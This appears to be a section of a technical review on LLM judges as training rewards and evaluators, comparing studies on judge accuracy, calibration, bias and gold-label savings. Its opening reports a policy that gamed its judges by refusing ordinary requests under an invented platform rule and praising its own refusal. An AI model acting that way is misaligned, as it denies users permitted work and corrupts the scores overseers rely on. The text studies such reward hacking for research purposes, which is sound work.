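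The rise came from a strategy the policy had learned, not from better replies. The policy refused the request, cited a made-up rule that forbade it, marked the end of the reply, and added a note praising the refusal. When asked for an essay on habits for success, for example, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy didn't stop it from working.

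The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The training would have looked like a great success from the gold judge's scores alone, so checking results against a stronger judge is much less safe than checking them against an answer key.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their judges chose the better of two stories, and those that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. Yet policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, and five of the eight differences were statistically clear.

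| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General chat requests | Creative writing |
| Gold evaluator | Reasons before scoring | Gives only a verdict |
| How the judges learned to reason | Imitated the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
| How the policies trained | GRPO on scores | Direct preference optimisation on fresh pairs of stories |
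| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Judges that gave better gold results | Those that reasoned | Those that gave only a verdict, in 7 of 8 cases |

The most likely explanation is how the judges learned to reason, because a test by Liu and colleagues supports it. When they skipped the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies exploited the reasoning judges too. The two studies therefore agree where their judges are most similar. Raychev and colleagues could not have copied the imitation stage exactly, because their gold evaluator writes no reasoning to imitate.

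The choice of gold evaluator may matter just as much. In both studies, the better rewards came from judges that worked the same way as the gold evaluator. A judge that closely resembles the evaluator probably makes the same errors, and a policy that exploits those errors will score well with both. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility. They also had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the story from the policies trained on verdicts alone in 42 of them, which is no better than chance.

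The other differences explain less. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with judges that compared pairs of replies, and the reasoning judge again did better, so the pairwise format isn't the cause. Training length could be part of the cause, since the sharp rise in gold scores came after step 460.

### Does accuracy on a fixed test predict the result of training?

Liu and colleagues' own judges give good reason for doubt. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

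| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement failed as a reward, and the two 4-billion-parameter judges had nearly the same agreement but opposite results. A more accurate version of a single judge can also be a worse reward. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version that scored 79.2% on the fixed test trained better policies than a later one that scored 82.3%. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier beat the original on a fixed test but trained a slightly worse policy.

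The best evidence in favour of fixed tests comes from a study of agents that operate smartphones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on ag
 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with each of four reward sources and measured its success rate on an easy set of tasks.

| Source of the reward | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on the fixed test | Trained agent's best success rate |
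|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 98.6% | 87.2% | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 39.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate judges did better, and the order is the same on the full set of 116 tasks. But there were only four reward sources, and the first, the benchmark's own checker, is a special case because it also measured success. The other three were language models with the same prompt and inputs, so it was easier to predict the agents' results from the judges' accuracy than it would be across different kinds of judge.

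GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were equally accurate as judges, but the agent trained against the one with fewer false positives performed better. This fits the idea that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives. However, the advantage depends on picking each agent's best checkpoint, and on the full task set it disappears at the final checkpoint. A developer who wants fewer false positives can combine judges. With GPT-5-mini running six judging methods, accepting a run when three methods approved gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

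A fixed test may predict some uses of a judge better than others. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed generator, and the models' test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Choosing among 16 answers favours those the reward model overrates, but much less than training against it does.

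Malik and colleagues then trained policies against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older form of reinforcement learning. The test identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The researchers penalised the policy for drifting from the starting model and reported the best checkpoint, and both choices would hide differences that appear only under heavy optimisation.

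Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These came from a different lineage, meaning that developers had built them on a different fine-tuned model from the policy. The policy was Tulu 3 8B, and even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct counted as different, although both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy also hurt, but less. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model. This could make shared blind spots more likely, because judges tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them.

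Accuracy also doesn't measure how finely a judge grades. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the scores don't show which of the six is best. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. Ratings also produced fewer ties.

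Many of these improvements were no larger than the variation between runs. The judge's accuracy and the training results also sometimes moved together. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess all the criteria at once instead of one at a time, its accuracy usually fell and the policies usually got worse.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

A judge is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* whether a judge stays calibrated as the model trained against it changes. They calibrated a judge with about 27 billion parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 steps.

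| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of hacking. Its average calibration error on the policy's answers was 0.074, about half that of the ordinary judge.

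Calibration alone probably doesn't explain the success. Wang also calibrated every judge on the policies' own answers before training, and the policies still exploited them, usually within 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.956 on the policy's answers during training, compared with 0.885 for Wang's best judge before training. The ordinary judge, at 0.943, also trained a good policy, and its 1.3-point deficit could be noise. GRPO is another reason to expect a small difference, because it compares answers only within a group, so a judge that scores every answer 0.1 too low produces the same training as one that is exactly right.

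The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so this was not a test of weak supervision. The results come from one run per reward, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. On 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained with the judge still improved to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, so somebody has to know the correct answers to problems of that kind.

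## Testing a judge where there is no answer key

Every test so far compares a judge's verdicts with gold labels. But weak supervision matters most for work that nobody can label reliably, such as deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing or whether a new model is safe. Unlabelled data can't replace the labels, since it may not even show which of two supervisors is better. So developers have to infer a judge's accuracy from its performance on tasks they can check, or find a substitute for gold labels.

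### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Some tasks lack an answer key only because nobody has made one. Experts can label a random sample of these tasks, and the judge's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the harder cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is estimating, from many research results, the probability that the next AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

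To trust a judge on such a task because it did well on checkable ones, a developer needs four premises:

1. The judge is accurate on the checkable tasks.
2. Accuracy on the checkable tasks goes together with accuracy on the uncheckable one.
3. Both the accuracy and this connection survive the move from the test to real use.
4. Whoever relies on the verdicts combines them correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss these issues for agents that learn to do research, but the reasoning also applies to judges. Only the first premise is easy to test.

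The best argument for the second premise is that a judge never sees the answer key. A proof looks the same to the judge whether or not someone has the correct marks, so if the judge checks each step in the same way, its error rate should be similar. Some people also expect that training on an increasingly wide range of checkable tasks will produce skill at uncheckable ones, and models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is weak evidence because people can tell good writing from bad, so their feedback was a reliable training signal.

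Their main objection is that nobody can measure the connection without a way to score the uncheckable task. Suppose a developer wants a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. If those evaluations don't measure honesty, even perfect predictions won't help. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* similarly cautions that evaluations by Petri, an automated auditing tool, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

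Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the third premise, because developers can keep training a model on data from real use. That seems too optimistic for judges. Retraining a judge requires labels for the new data, which are missing here, and judges tend to catch fewer errors as generators improve. Training a generator on human approval also leaves in place the errors that people don't notice.

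The fourth premise can fail even if every verdict is reasonable. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw when it is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%.

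This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its strength depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In most sciences, later results expose earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't rely on this, because researchers might discover an error only after deploying a misaligned model. When a judge helps choose between research proposals, a wrong choice mostly wastes time, and the outcome provides some feedback.

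They suggest sandwiching-style tests, or tests on finished research too recent for the model to have learned the results. These tests make the step from checkable to uncheckable work smaller, but somebody must still know the answers.

### Experts in place of an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the proposal that researcher scored higher.

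Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%, based on the scores of people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label.

Scores on so few pairs are imprecise. A good interval for a proportion p̂ measured on n independent items is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

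with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (85 pairs without ties) | 77% | 67% to 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| A score exactly at chance | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest | 41% | 32% to 51% |

If 19 models guessed independently, the top score would average about 60%, so Fable 5's lead could be luck. The best evidence against luck is that Fable 5's score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. Both results come from the same 92 pairs, though.

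Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%. Seven models scored below 50%, but a score has to fall below about 40% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. If a model were reliably below chance, reversing its verdicts would make it a useful judge.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the pairs are not independent. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of these appear in ten pairs each. A model that misjudges one of the four will probably get several pairs wrong. When m items share a cause of error and their results have a correlation of r, the variance of their average grows by a factor of

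$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so ten pairs contain about as much information as three independent ones. If that were true of all four proposals, the interval for Fable 5 would be roughly 45% to 75%. The same correction applies whenever a judge reads several answers to one question. On the 52 pairs without these proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%. That eight-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence that researchers do better than the best model is weaker than it appears from the scores of 77% and 60%.

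Testing two judges on the same items reduces the uncertainty, as it does for the scores behind PGR. If one judge alone is right on b items and the other alone on c, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Fable 5's 12-point improvement with more reasoning is a net gain of about 11 pairs. If the extra reasoning corrected 20 verdicts and made 9 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the improvement would be 5.7 points, compared with 7.3 if the two runs had used different pairs.

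Even with better statistics, the experts' judgements could still be wrong. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Keeping only strong-confidence judgements after discussion raised this to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference in score raised it further, so the benchmark contains the cases where experts were surest. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Researchers had about six minutes per proposal for the initial ratings, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

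A high score would show that a model could stand in for these researchers when somebody wants their opinion, but not that the preferred proposals lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. If the researchers share a mistaken view, a judge that shares it will score higher.

A low score is ambiguous too, because a judge that disagrees with the experts may be right. But at least some of the disagreement in *TASTE* is clearly the models' fault. The models were instructed not to favour the proposal that best answered the question it was written for, but they often did when two proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 such pairs.

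Experimental results are a better standard where they exist. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TASTE* used different models and tasks, so the two papers' results don't conflict, but together they suggest that a model can be good at research decisions and bad at predicting experts' preferences. This approach needs a measurable score for each task, so it can't be used for a safety assessment whose outcome nobody can measure.

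### Consistent judges that are wrong

A tester can ask a judge the same question twice, or swap the order of the two answers it is comparing, without knowing which answer is better. These tests can reveal a bad judge, but they can't show that a judge is good.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning they nearly always repeated their verdicts. Yet both often favoured an answer because of its position. When each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from this by 19 percentage points. If it always picked one of the two answers, its choice must have depended on their order in at least 38% of pairs.

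Judges' biases also change as models do. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges, although earlier studies had reported a strong one. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models and found that judges' preference for length had weakened, while their preference for their own outputs had strengthened. A tester who checks only for the biases that were common in 2023 may miss the ones that matter now.

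A judge that agrees with people isn't necessarily correct either. MT-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, uses people's preferences between chatbot replies as its labels, while JudgeBench's labels show which answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Agreement with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
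| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

The three judges score about the same on agreement with human preferences, but almost 30 points apart on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The benchmarks use different questions as well as different labels, so the difference between preference and correctness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who could measure only agreement with people would have had little reason to choose one of these judges over another.

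Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's κ, which, like CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with people on 84.8% of pairs, excluding those that people called a tie, but its κ is only 0.489. Chance can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues treat all of it as a correction for chance. If each reply wins half the time, 84.8% agreement gives a κ of about 0.70. The most likely reason for the rest of the gap is that κ includes the ties.

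### Edits that should change the verdict

It can be easier to tell whether an edit makes a text worse than to tell how good the text is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* to test judges without a full answer key. They make a small edit to a text and check whether the judge's verdict changes when it should, and only then.

Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers edited claims to test this. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order and kept the meaning. Others widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it sound more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three people labelled each of the 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the edit, and the researchers kept an edit if at least two of them confirmed its intended effect.

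For each judge, Chen and colleagues report two numbers:

- **Invariance** is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it.
- **Sensitivity** is how often the verdict changes after an edit that should.

Invariance and sensitivity mean little separately, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Moving a judge's threshold also trades one off against the other. The researchers therefore had the judges give graded scores and compared the judges at thresholds where invariance was at least 0.90.

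Across seven judges, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven were more sensitive to changes in a claim's scope than in its certainty. Their verdicts changed in 44.5% of cases when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but in only 21.0% when it removed a hedge.

The method works only when people can agree on what an edit does. Chen and colleagues had to drop two kinds of edit that lengthened the text, because the labellers disagreed about whether the extra words added to what was claimed. Artificial edits may also be easier or harder to notice than a generator's real mistakes. Low sensitivity is a good reason to reject a judge, but a judge that scores well has only been shown to notice the kinds of change that were tested.

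### Labels that a judge can guess from the surface

Chen and colleagues also test the labels by checking how many a simple predictor gets right when given only the surface features of each pair of answers, such as length. On five public sets of labels, it got between 55% and 67% right, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Guessing would get about 50% right.

A high figure means that a judge can agree with the labels without assessing what they are supposed to measure. The labels may still be right, since better answers may really be longer. Attempts to remove such a pattern can reverse it. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers, so the shorter answer was the right one in 59.7% of pairs.

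A tester can run this check before spending anything on a judge. If the predictor does well, the most useful cases are the ones it gets wrong, because a judge that relies on the same features will get them wrong too. Better still, the tester can balance the set so that length and format no longer predict the label, as long as they repeat the check afterwards.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

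Even an inaccurate judge can help to estimate how often a generator is correct, as long as its error rates are known. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share m of all outputs, where

$$m = p\,t + (1-p)\,f \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

The judge in the first section's example accepted 76 of 80 correct proofs and 12 of 20 wrong ones, so t = 0.95 and f = 0.60. If it then accepts 810 of 1,000 new proofs, the corrected estimate is (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.60, so 60% of the new proofs are probably correct, not the 81% it accepted.

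The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because t and f are themselves estimates. With N new outputs, and with n₁ correct and n₀ wrong outputs in the labelled test, the standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

The standard error here is 0.137, so the 95% interval runs from 33% to 87%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 wrong proofs, which put the false-positive rate anywhere between 39% and 78%. Having the judge read a million new proofs would barely narrow the 95% interval. Testing the judge on 200 wrong proofs would narrow it to between 47% and 73%, if the measured false-positive rate stayed the same. The factor in front also matters. If a judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, t − f is small and the estimate is nearly useless.

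All of this assumes that the judge's error rates from the test still hold. If the new proofs come from a stronger generator and the judge accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the true share of correct proofs is 44%, and the mistake would not be detectable from the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues point out that any flaw in the labelled set also affects the correction. The correction is therefore safest when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the judge is assessing, but such a sample is not available for a task with no answer key.

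### How many gold labels a judge can save

A developer might reduce the number of gold labels it needs by labeling only a few outputs and having a judge assess the rest. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce that number by more than half.

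Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Accepting every answer would be 90% accurate, so a judge with an accuracy of 90% or less does no better than that, and at least half of its rejections must be mistakes. In the best case, out of 100 answers, it rejects all 10 wrong ones along with 10 correct ones. Gold labels are still necessary to find out how many of the rejected answers are wrong.

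The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the number of gold labels needed is 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the judge. For the ideal judge in this example, ρ² is 0.44, so 556 gold labels are enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed. The proof judge with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.60 would be 89.5% accurate on this model but would save only 14% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

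The limit applies to estimates of a model's overall accuracy. It doesn't rule out using a weak judge to find individual errors, and a judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. But a weak supervisor will often be less accurate than the stronger model, and the developer then needs at least half as many gold labels as it would without a judge. Those labels must come from people or tests that can tell when the stronger model is wrong.
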